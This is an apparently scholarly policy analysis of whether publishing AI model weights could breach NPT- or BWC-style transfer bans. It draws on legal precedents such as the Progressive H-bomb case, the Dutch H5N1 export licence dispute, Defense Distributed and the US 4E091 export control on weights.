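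The act also lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure. Such an order against a publisher is a prior restraint, which blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts treat prior restraints with great suspicion because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left room for narrow exceptions, such as an order against publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Forty years later it refused, by six votes to three, to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart's test in that case was whether publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the nation.

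In 1950 the US Atomic Energy Commission, without going to court, asked *Scientific American* not to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine stopped its presses, changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

### United States v. The Progressive

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. In February 1979 he finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". He said his information was already in the public domain.

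On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy, which ran the weapons programme, to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of the article was restricted data and that publishing it would go against American efforts to prevent proliferation. They offered to help rewrite the secret parts so that the rest could appear. The magazine declined and said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March and the next day obtained a temporary order blocking publication.

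Judge Robert Warren then had to decide whether to issue a longer injunction. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he couldn't find in public sources, and that it could help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it away from dead ends. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because a country also needs a large industrial base and a team of skilled scientists. He also rejected the argument that the information was public because its pieces were, reasoning that it took skill to choose the right pieces and fit them together, and that other readers might not manage it.

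The experts disagreed about how much time the article would save another country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Is the H-Bomb Secret Out?* (1979) sets out their statements. Bethe, now on the government's side, judged that publication would "substantially hasten" other countries' hydrogen bombs. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at Livermore, thought it would help a foreign design team "only by a few days". Both the article and the lawsuit troubled the federation, which proposed that a panel mediate. Warren adopted the idea and offered the parties five mediators, including weapons scientists and people from the media. The government agreed, but the magazine refused.

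Warren granted the injunction in late March 1979, and he knew of no earlier order like it against a publication in American history. It covered only the technical passages, which he thought the public didn't need for a debate on nuclear policy. His main reason was that a later court could correct the error if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. This reasoning applies to model weights in one respect, because a court that wrongly allows an upload cannot get the copies back.

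The injunction lasted about six months. The federation had predicted that if the case dragged on, more copies of the article would circulate and other journals would be tempted to defy the government. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher of nuclear weapons. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government abandoned the case after other newspapers had published the secret, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November 1979. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), so no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning.

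Warren's opinion does not cite the NPT, and the officials who objected relied on American policy and law. A foreign government would have had little basis for complaint under Article I, since the publisher was a private magazine and the United States had sued to stop publication. Even a duty to "prohibit and prevent" would not obviously have made the United States liable, because it used the strongest legal means it had.

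Warren held that the words "communicates, transmits or discloses" in the 1954 act include publishing in a magazine. Article I has none of those verbs, only "transfer". If an AI treaty also banned disclosing weights or making them available, a publisher would have little room to argue that an upload is a different kind of act from those the treaty bans.

The case also shows that a state that promises to prevent uploads has to act before publication, because afterwards it can only remove the file from the places it can reach. In the United States that would probably mean a prior restraint, which a court might refuse to grant. If the treaty required the state to succeed, it would still be in breach, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention does not allow a party to use its internal law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty.

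### The Iraqi documents

In March 2006 the Bush administration set up a public website for about 48,000 boxes of documents that American forces had captured in Iraq. As Broad reported in *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (2006), Republicans in Congress had urged the release, saying it would help people understand the danger Saddam Hussein had posed. An army research office hosted the documents and invited Arabic speakers around the world to help translate them.

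Roughly a dozen of the documents, which concerned Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War, alarmed nuclear weapons experts. According to *U.S. Reveals WMD Secrets* (2006), the experts regarded them as a blueprint for would-be bomb makers. About two weeks before the site closed, scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained, and officials quickly removed two documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also protested privately to an American ambassador because its officials feared that the documents could help states such as Iran.

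The government closed the whole site at the start of November, after the *New York Times* had asked about the complaints. According to Cornwell's *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* (2006), a spokesman for the director of national intelligence told reporters that a review would make sure the content was fit for the public. But the Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* notes that reviewers had cleared the documents before they went online.

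Coverage of the shutdown focuses on the papers' content and mentions no lawsuit. The government could close its own website without a court order. As worded, the definition of restricted data has no exception for papers written abroad, so a private person who posted the same documents might have been in a much worse position.

An Article I complaint would have been stronger in 2006 than in 1979 because the state itself was the publisher, so nobody would have had to explain why a private act counted as the government's. However, the site gave away documents, not explosive devices, so the complaint would have had to rest on the assistance clause and name a country that the documents had helped, and the IAEA only feared that they might help Iran.

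The United States could also have argued that it published the nuclear papers by mistake. That defence is stronger under the assistance clause than under the transfer clause, because "encourage" and "induce" imply a purpose and a court might read "assist" the same way.

### What the lack of complaints proves

A publisher's government could argue that the NPT's parties have accepted publication in practice, because none of them seems to have objected to it under Article I. Under the Vienna Convention, though, later practice counts only if it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means. A state's failure to object is poor evidence that it agrees if it had little reason to object. In 1979 the United States was already fighting the publication in court, and in 2006 it had closed the site by the time most governments could have heard about the problem.

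The two cases are also about documents, so at most they suggest that states don't regard publishing information about a bomb as transferring a bomb. That helps someone who publishes model weights only if weights are more like a bomb design than a bomb.

### Khosla, Andreessen and the Manhattan Project

In March 2024, the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla argued about a version of this comparison. Andreessen accused Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, of lobbying to ban open source. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) quotes Khosla's reply: "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Khosla added that AI was more serious for national security, because the United States was in an economic war with China that it had to win.

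Andreessen rejected the comparison, writing that "AI isn't nukes, it's math" and that companies and open-source communities should be free to pursue it. He first accepted it for the sake of argument. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, its laboratories ought to have strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed that China was already downloading American AI research every night. On that premise, as Hetzner reported in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (2024), he concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately, then called every part of this argument absurd.

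Both men had money at stake in OpenAI. Khosla's firm had invested $50 million in 2019, and Reilly (2024), in *Apocalypse Not*, notes that Andreessen was also an investor. Reilly was tired of people in the industry invoking catastrophe to describe chatbots. Khosla agreed with Andreessen that the leading laboratories needed better security, and he has kept to his general view. Gordon (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*, reports that Khosla used the phrase "techno-economic war" again two years later.

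Khosla asked rhetorically whether anyone would open-source the Manhattan Project. The United States did publish part of it in August 1945, when it released the Smyth Report but withheld the weapon designs and the plutonium. The comparison therefore depends on which part of the project an open model resembles. Khosla also argued for keeping an advantage over China. That reasoning would allow giving a model to a trusted ally, which a ban on transfer "to any recipient whatsoever" would forbid.

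Andreessen was right that weights are numbers, but that doesn't help much with a treaty, because a computer can load those numbers and run the model. A bomb design is also mostly mathematics and drawings, but anyone who has one still has to build the bomb. His better point was that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons should be willing to guard it as they would those weapons, and in 2024 the companies were not doing so.

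### A design and a finished model

The NPT's safeguards apply to fissile material, which the reader of a bomb design still lacks. Inspectors can count fuel rods and measure enriched uranium whether or not the state has a design. Governments disliked the publication of Morland's article but could tolerate it because a reader in a country under safeguards would still have had to get plutonium or enriched uranium past the inspectors.

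In AI, the training run is the closest counterpart to producing fissile material. Each is the slow, expensive step that needs a large industrial site and that outsiders have some chance of noticing. If a developer publishes only training code and a detailed technical report, readers still have to do the training run themselves, but they can skip it if the developer publishes the weights.

| Published item | What the recipient still needs | What inspectors could still watch |
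|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Fissile material, factories, specialists | Nuclear material and the plants that make it |
| Training code and technical report | Data, engineers, and enough chips for a large training run | Large computing sites |
| Model weights | Enough chips to run the model | Very little, unless they watched ordinary rented servers |

Anyone who downloads DeepSeek-V3's weights gets the benefit of the computation used to train it and has to supply only the computation to run it. Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, compared with six in training, because it skips the steps that adjust the weights. That is 7.4×10^10 FLOP per token, or 7.4×10^13 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words). The computation used in the main training run would be enough to generate about 45 billion such answers.

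Weights also give the recipient more than a single warhead would, because a bomb works only once, while the holder of a model can keep using it and give copies away. But nuclear bombs are all built to explode, and most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless. Comparing weights to a nuclear device shows only that the recipient gets something finished, not how dangerous the weights are.

### The need for hardware and skill

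Defenders of open release can reply that a downloaded model isn't finished, because running, adapting and misusing a large one all take equipment and expertise. Most individuals do lack the means to run one. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. But one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory, and companies rent out such machines. A government ministry, a university department or a criminal group with some money could run the model on one.

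The reply is stronger for large-scale use. A group running a hundred thousand copies at once would need many chips, which a state could plausibly notice or refuse to sell. Chip controls would therefore still limit what a recipient could do with published weights, though they would not stop the recipient from having the model.

The effort needed to adapt a model depends on the change. Turning V3 into R1 took almost a fifth as much computation as the original training run, and it needed some of the best engineers in the field. Removing a model's refusals takes far less effort and is already common. So the need for skill protects the public fairly well against someone trying to make an open model much more capable, but hardly at all against someone who only wants to remove its refusals.

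The risk of misuse depends largely on whether the harm requires anything physical. A model that explained nuclear weapon design perfectly would still leave its user without plutonium or a factory, much like Morland's readers. For such weapons, an open model is like a published design, except that it can also answer questions, which makes up for some missing expertise. A cyberattack requires no scarce or controlled material that inspectors could count. An attacker with a capable model needs only a computer, a network connection and a target.

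The hardware barrier to running a published model also falls over time. Computer memory and processing get cheaper, and engineers keep finding ways to shrink models, so a file that only a well-equipped institution can run in its first year may run on an ordinary office machine some years later. By contrast, Morland's article has been in libraries since 1979, and plutonium is as hard for its readers to get now as it was then.

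## The H5N1 papers: a Dutch licence to publish, and the Biological Weapons Convention

Like the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans transfer "to any recipient whatsoever". In 2012 one of its parties, the Netherlands, treated the publication of a virus study as an export that needed a licence.

### The same phrase with a different controlled item

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons, while Article I of the BWC forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep them. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* reproduces Article III, under which each party undertakes "not to transfer to any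 recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly" any of the agents, toxins, weapons, equipment or means of delivery that Article I specifies. Article III also bans helping, encouraging or inducing any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them.

The BWC doesn't allow any state to own the weapons, so Article III binds every party. A government that downloaded a controlled item and posted it again would break the same clause as the first publisher, whereas the NPT's ban on transfer binds only the nuclear powers. Article III also bans helping any state to acquire the weapons, while the NPT lets nuclear powers help one another.

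The larger difference is in the controlled item. Article I covers biological agents and toxins only when their types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and it sets no threshold. A vaccine laboratory may keep a flask of a deadly bacterium that a weapons factory may not, but the laboratory would have to justify growing it by the tonne. Kanetake, in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*, a study of export control law, points out that the convention has no list of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) and no verification system. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines its weapons by purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals and an organisation to monitor them.

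If an AI treaty copied the BWC and banned the transfer of models that have no peaceful justification, almost any general-purpose model would fall outside the ban, and its developer could post it publicly. The quantity test would not help, because one copy of a file is as useful as a thousand. The type test might catch a model trained only to attack power grids, though its publisher would say that defenders need it to test their own systems. Parties to the BWC already have this dispute over biodefence, in which governments develop dangerous agents to prepare against them. Kanetake adds that the meaning of "peaceful purposes" varies with the national authority applying it.

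Under a ban on transfer "to any recipient whatsoever", a complaining state would not have to show who received the model. But under a BWC-style definition it would still have to show that the model had no peaceful justification, so the upload would not automatically be a breach.

Article X, by contrast, commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and requires them to avoid hampering one another's development. Developing countries have long complained that rich states honour Article III and neglect Article X. In 2011 Iran called restrictions on medical and agricultural know-how a "direct violation" of Article X. If an AI treaty had a similar article, a publisher's government could readily cite it in its own defence, because posting a useful model is about the fullest exchange possible.

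### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is an influenza virus that spreads mainly among birds. By 2011 it had infected a few hundred people, most of them through contact with birds, and more than half of the confirmed patients had died. Virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to pass from person to person. Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, each produced a strain that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. The US government funded both projects.

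Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises it on research open to misuse, to review both manuscripts. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over either journal. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the papers only after removing some details of the methods. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, authorised researchers would have received the full versions.

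Nobody had a system for deciding who those researchers were or for getting the details to them, and the editor of *Science* later gave this as the reason his journal preferred full publication. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) also describes a diplomatic problem. Under an agreement reached in 2011, countries with outbreaks share virus samples expecting to benefit from the research, and they might stop if rich countries kept the results to themselves. A government that hid the methods could also be suspected of working on weapons.

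In February 2012 a meeting organised by the World Health Organization recommended full publication. In March the board reviewed revised text and reversed its advice, although a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's findings. *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online about a month before Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June. The Dutch government required an export licence for Fouchier's paper, but the American government never asked for one for either paper.

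### The Dutch demand for an export licence

Article III lists only physical things, so it does not cover a manuscript about a virus. The Dutch demand for a licence came from export law, which covers much more. In 2002 the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports, decided that its members should also control transfers of information. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have effective controls, including export controls, to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The European Union put controls on information transfers into Regulation 428/2009, which it replaced in 2021.

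The regulation required a licence to export listed dual-use items, including "technology", meaning specific information necessary to develop, produce or use the listed goods. Highly pathogenic H5 viruses were on the list. "Export" included sending technology electronically to a destination outside the EU. Charatsis adds in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that making controlled information available abroad also needed a licence, whatever the scientist's intentions. Like the American ban on disclosing restricted data, the EU rule covered publication far more plainly than the NPT's "transfer" does.

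In April 2012, when *Science* was ready to publish, the Dutch ministry responsible for trade announced that Fouchier needed an export licence. The maximum penalty for exporting without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that many Dutch officials wanted to block publication outright and found no other legal tool. But in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, State Secretary Henk Bleker said that publication was not banned and that the document only needed a licence before it could leave the country.

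The government discussed the risks and benefits with international experts on 23 April, according to a letter it sent to parliament the following month. Fouchier applied for the licence under protest the next day, and Bleker granted it on 27 April. His ministry said he had weighed the freedom of research and publication, health, and safety, and had taken the American board's new advice into account. Enemark finds it unclear how the government reached its decision.

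By then American editors and reviewers had held a version of the manuscript for about half a year. The licence could still determine whether everyone else got it, which is most of what matters for a scientific paper. A licence at that stage would come too late for model weights, because each outside reviewer with a copy would already have the working model.

### Two exceptions, and how the district court read them

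The Erasmus Medical Center objected formally to the licence requirement. The government rejected the objection in December 2012, and the dispute went to the District Court of Noord-Holland in Haarlem. Fouchier's side relied on two exceptions in the regulation.

One exemption covered information "in the public domain", defined as technology or software made available without restrictions on its further spread. Fouchier argued that earlier publications had already described his methods and the mutations he studied, and that he had only used public information in a systematic way. The other covered "basic scientific research", defined as work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. Fouchier said he wanted to understand how influenza comes to spread through the air among mammals.

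On 20 September 2013 the court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that because non-proliferation was a priority of the regulation, the exceptions should be read narrowly. It found that the study was not in the public domain, because Fouchier had gone beyond known methods in selecting and describing the relevant genetic changes. The court took *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as a further sign that it contained something new. Judge Warren had given much the same answer in the *Progressive* case, when the magazine argued that the pieces of its article were already public.

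On basic research, the court held that producing an airborne H5N1 virus was a practical goal, and that researchers may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic. If they could, the court thought, the state would fail in its duties under Resolution 1540. This is the weaker half of the ruling, because a scientist often has to make something to learn how it works, and on the court's reading much experimental science would have a practical goal. Enemark, however, warns that a scientist may abuse the distinction by calling a project applied to win a grant and basic to avoid export controls.

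The public-domain exception is also partly circular, because publishing the paper would itself put it in the public domain. Export Law Blog called this a conundrum for lawyers, who often cite publication as evidence that research is exempt. The Dutch government answered that publication could not undo an earlier decision to restrict the material. The EU wording supports that answer because it exempts only what "has" been made available, so a first release still needs a licence. The American exclusion also covers information that is being published.

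Under the district court's reasoning, an AI developer would have trouble using either exception if weights were on the control list. The weights would be new even if the developer trained them on public data with published methods, and training a model for people to use is a practical aim. But once the weights are public, a compressed copy of the same model might well count as public-domain material. The licence requirement would then apply to very little beyond the first release.

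### Why the appeal court annulled the ruling

Fouchier appealed, and on 18 June 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set aside the district court's ruling on procedural grounds. Some accounts give a later date because the judiciary did not publish the decision online until July. An appeal can succeed only if the court could put the appellant in a better position. Fouchier had received a licence without restrictions or conditions and had suffered no damage apart from legal fees, so no order could improve his position. The court would not rule merely because the answer might matter in future cases. It concluded that the government should not have considered the objection and that the district court should not have heard the case.

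The appeal court therefore didn't decide whether the research was basic, whether it was in the public domain, or whether the regulation covered the manuscript at all. It neither endorsed nor rejected the district court's reading of the exceptions. When the district court ruled in 2013, CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* relayed a report that later Dutch studies of the same kind would also need permits. After the annulment, only the government's own interpretation supported that conclusion.

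The Dutch government took the outcome as vindication and told the lower house of parliament that the ruling left the export control system in place. It did, but it didn't settle whether publishing the work required a licence. Enemark thinks European scientists still can't tell, and considers this unacceptable when the penalty is so severe. By the appeal court's reasoning, a scientist can get an answer only after the government refuses a licence or attaches conditions to it. An open-model developer that received its licence within three days would, like Fouchier, be unable to get a ruling on whether it had needed one.

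### Export law and treaty breach

The H5N1 case is better evidence than the nuclear cases that a state may regard publication as a kind of export, because the Netherlands took that position in a formal decision and defended it in court. But the decision applied an EU regulation to a private scientist and did not interpret Article III of the BWC. Enemark, who discusses that article, reports no government that accused the Netherlands or the United States of breaching it.

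Such a complaint would have been weak, like one over the Iraqi documents, because the paper was information and only the ban on assistance could apply. The research also had a peaceful justification in the study of pandemics. The complaint would have been easier to make in one respect than in the *Progressive* case, because the Dutch government had approved the publication.

Under the BWC, officials can therefore weigh benefits and risks without breaching the treaty, because applying it involves asking whether an item has a peaceful justification. A clause like NPT Article I bans the transfer of a controlled item to anyone, however great the benefit, so a licence would only make the state's breach easier to prove. A licence to publish weights makes sense only for models that the treaty requires states to regulate without banning their transfer, as Miotti's draft does for models B and C.

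### What a licence to publish weights could do

A licence requirement lets a government decide whether to allow publication before it happens, without the lawsuit that the American government needed in the *Progressive* case. Publishing without permission is an offence even if the model turns out to be harmless. If a treaty required states to prohibit and prevent certain uploads, a working licence system with real penalties would also be good evidence that a government had taken reasonable steps.

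Enemark doubts that the Dutch government could measure the risks and benefits it claimed to weigh, because it had little undisputed data and no common scale for comparing public health with security. Officials judging a model would have somewhat better data, because they could require a laboratory to test what the model does before they decide, while nobody could test Fouchier's virus on people. But recipients can fine-tune the model after release, so the tests may understate the danger of the versions people end up using.

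Ordinary licensing practice would give officials little help. According to Kanetake, they usually look at the country of destination, the end user and the proposed use, and international rules give them hardly any guidance on judging the risk. A public upload has no particular destination or end user. The Dutch officials had to consider every possible recipient, and Enemark complains that the regulation allowed them only to refuse or to permit full publication.

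Enemark's alternative is a "permit for targeted export". The government would first let the journal's reviewers examine the paper. If the science was sound but open publication seemed too risky, the author would list the foreign researchers who needed the findings, and the permit would cover them. The government would then send the findings and the list to all parties to the BWC through the convention's office in Geneva. Fouchier once estimated that about 1,000 experts at more than 100 organisations could have received his results directly. Enemark admits that recipients might pass the paper on, but expects the permit to prevent much of the spread that publication in a major journal would cause.

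For AI models, this resembles release to vetted researchers. A government could permit outside safety testing without permitting a public upload, and there would be a record of who held copies. Under an NPT-style transfer clause, this would be no safer legally than open release, because each researcher is still a recipient. Enemark proposes sending the controlled item to every government for the sake of trust, which would defeat the purpose of such a clause.

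Leaked weights would also do more harm than a leaked H5N1 paper. Engel-Glatter (2014), in *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu*, considers how much tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a paper can't convey, a reader would need to repeat the work. Enemark similarly argues that weapons programmes depend on organisation and management that are hard to pass on. A stranger with a leaked H5N1 paper would still lack all of this, but one with leaked weights would need only a suitable server to run them, and could post them again for everyone else. A targeted permit for weights would therefore depend on the security of its least careful recipient, and the government would have to inspect recipients' computers as well as check their identities.

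Nor could a government usefully revoke a licence once the developer had published, since it could not recall the copies.

A licensing requirement also applies only in the country that imposes it. If the Netherlands had refused Fouchier a licence, he could not lawfully have sent his paper to *Science*, but Kawaoka's study of the same question would still have appeared in *Nature*. Similarly, a country that licensed its own open models would not prevent comparable releases elsewhere unless other countries with capable laboratories applied much the same test. A treaty could require them to do so, but the BWC does not. It leaves each party to judge what is peaceful.

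## Files posted online under US export law: gun designs and model weights

The Dutch government made a scientist ask permission before he published. But in the United States, the Commerce Department's export rules stop applying to a file once someone has published it, with a few exceptions, including one the department made for files that tell a machine how to make a gun.

### The public-domain exclusion

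Two departments run most American export controls. The State Department controls arms under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls items with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under either, an exporter may need a licence, depending on the item, its destination and its user.

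Section 734.7 of the EAR contains the public-domain exclusion. The current text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats unclassified technology or software as published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Libraries, open subscriptions, conferences that the interested public can attend and posting on a public website all qualify. The EAR do not apply to published material, so nobody needs a licence from BIS to send it anywhere.

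The exclusion covers the first act of publication as well as later copying. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it, so a developer needs no permission beforehand. Even a manuscript sent to a journal's foreign reviewers counts as published if the author intends it to be made public once the journal accepts it. An author in Fouchier's position would have needed no licence under that wording.

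The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has a matching exclusion in the general notes to its control lists. The notes exempt technology and software "in the public domain", defined almost exactly as in section 734.7, and add that copyright does not take an item out of the public domain. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose 48 member governments coordinate nuclear exports, also exempts public-domain technology in its guidelines, and both groups exempt basic scientific research. The EU copied these notes into its regulation, so Fouchier could rely on them in Haarlem.

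The NSG's version matters most for a treaty modelled on the NPT. Governments founded the group after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Every member is a party to the NPT, so dozens of NPT parties have agreed in writing that their controls on nuclear technology don't cover information the public already has. But the exclusion has never covered equipment or materials, so a centrifuge stays controlled even if its owner makes it available to everyone. A publisher who relies on the exclusion must therefore first show that weights are information.

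The publisher also has to release the weights without restricting their further spread. WilmerHale's legal guide *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) warns that whether an open-weight model counts as published may depend on its licence. A licence that forbids military use restricts how people use a model but arguably still lets them pass it on. Sharing the weights with vetted researchers who promise not to pass them on would not count as publication. Under the EAR, a developer could therefore need an export licence to give a controlled model to ten foreign safety researchers, even if it could publish the same model without one.

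Section 734.7 has two exceptions. One concerns encryption software, which the US government controlled as a munition until 1996. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless the source code meets certain conditions. For years the main condition was sending BIS and the National Security Agency a link to the code, but since 2021 BIS has required the link only for non-standard cryptography. A similar rule for AI would let a developer post weights after telling the government where to find them. The other exception came out of a long dispute about guns.

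### Defense Distributed

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit run by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic parts. People downloaded them about 100,000 times within days. On 8 May the State Department told Wilson to take down the Liberator files and nine other sets until it could decide whether the ITAR covered them. He complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

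The State Department argued that posting a file can be an export, because the ITAR count disclosing technical data to a foreign person as an export and foreigners can read a public website. The ITAR have a public-domain exclusion, but the department's position was that nobody could bring controlled data within it simply by posting the data without permission. State therefore treated the posting itself as the offence, whereas under the Commerce Department's EAR, posting a file removes it from control.

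Wilson's organisation sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the department had imposed a prior restraint on speech. A federal judge in Texas refused to suspend the controls while the case went on, and in September 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one. The majority compared the harms without deciding whether the files were protected speech. If the court wrongly kept the files offline, Wilson would suffer a temporary loss, but if it wrongly let them online, they would stay there permanently, on foreign websites if necessary. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article. The dissenting judge, Edith Jones, thought the government was restraining speech on a thin legal basis. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018.

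In a settlement that took effect in the summer of 2018, the State Department agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files from 1 August and to pay almost $40,000 towards its costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the publication, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik, in Seattle, blocked the department's decision. He extended the order in August but observed that Wilson could still email or mail the files to people within the United States. In November 2019 he set the decision aside on administrative grounds, because the department had maintained for years that the files endangered national security and hadn't adequately explained why it had changed its position.

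Meanwhile the government was moving most ordinary firearms from State's control to Commerce's. BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021) dates Commerce's rule to 23 January 2020, effective on 9 March. Under section 734.7, the EAR would have stopped covering any gun file once someone posted it, so Commerce added a paragraph that keeps certain published files under the EAR. More states sued, and another judge in Seattle blocked the transfer of control over gun files to Commerce. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated his injunction, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), State's rule took full effect on 26 May 2021, and requests for licences to post these files now go to Commerce.

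The added paragraph covers only software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), that someone posts on the internet in an electronic format. The file must also be ready to insert into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. The examples of formats are AMF, which describes three-dimensional objects, and G-code, which lists instructions for moving a machine's tool. The paragraph does not cover a printed book of gun drawings, even if a skilled machinist could work from it.

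Commerce thus distinguished a file that a machine can use directly from a description that a person must interpret. Model weights are the first kind, while a technical report on how a laboratory trained its model is more like the book of drawings. Someone who prints a gun still needs plastic and a few metal parts, but a computer that loads a model needs nothing else, which strengthens the case for covering weights.

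Commerce needed only one paragraph to bring publication under its export controls, and the negotiators of an AI treaty could do the same. But they would have to expect disputes over borderline cases. A gunsmith may argue that a design file isn't "ready" if other software has to convert it first, and a developer could post an encrypted model and release the key a month later.

### Classification 4E091

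On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned exports of AI chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights, classification 4E091. In the Commerce Control List, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as distinct from equipment (A) and software (D). BIS therefore treated weights as know-how rather than a product, which helps a publisher who argues that weights are information. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that weights combined with the model's architecture are the entire working model.

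The classification covered weights from training runs of more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. WilmerHale reports that BIS believed no existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced models to meet them soon. The threshold is a hundred times the 10^24 FLOP at which both Miotti's and MIRI's drafts ban models. Test model D, at 3×10^24 FLOP, is at 3 per cent of the threshold, so a developer could have sold it privately to a foreign customer without a licence under 4E091.

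King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes a licence requirement for exporting the weights of models above the threshold to any country. Companies based in 18 partner countries chosen by the United States could use an exception if they stored the weights securely. BIS would presumptively refuse licences for customers based elsewhere. The control also covered foreign developers who trained their models on chips subject to US rules.

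BIS exempted published weights, whatever the model's size. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model, so a release anywhere in the world could raise the threshold for all closed models. If someone published the weights of a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, a company's secret model trained with 2×10^26 would no longer be controlled, even though its training took twice the original threshold.

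A closed model built from a published one was also exempt, provided that the developer hadn't added much training. Summaries of this limit conflict. WilmerHale gives it as 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever is higher, while an article in the National Law Review gives 2.5×10^25 or 25 per cent of the operations used for the most advanced open model. If that model took 2×10^26 operations and a company privately trained it for another 3×10^25, the company would need an export licence under WilmerHale's limit, which would be 2×10^25, but not under the article's, which would be 5×10^25.

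BIS's security conditions distinguished sharply between leaking weights and publishing them. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of much of the regulation, includes guidelines for companies that wanted approval to run large data centres abroad. These companies had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines, limit how fast data could leave through any interface, and have no windows in their server rooms. The guidelines end with an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company could therefore lose its approval for guarding weights carelessly, but not for publishing them on purpose. Under a transfer clause, the publisher would be in breach, while a company whose weights were stolen would have a defence.

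### Why BIS exempted published weights

BIS warned in the opening of the rule, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons by giving them protocols and troubleshooting advice. That danger is the same whether the user downloads the model or pays for access to it. BIS still exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks.

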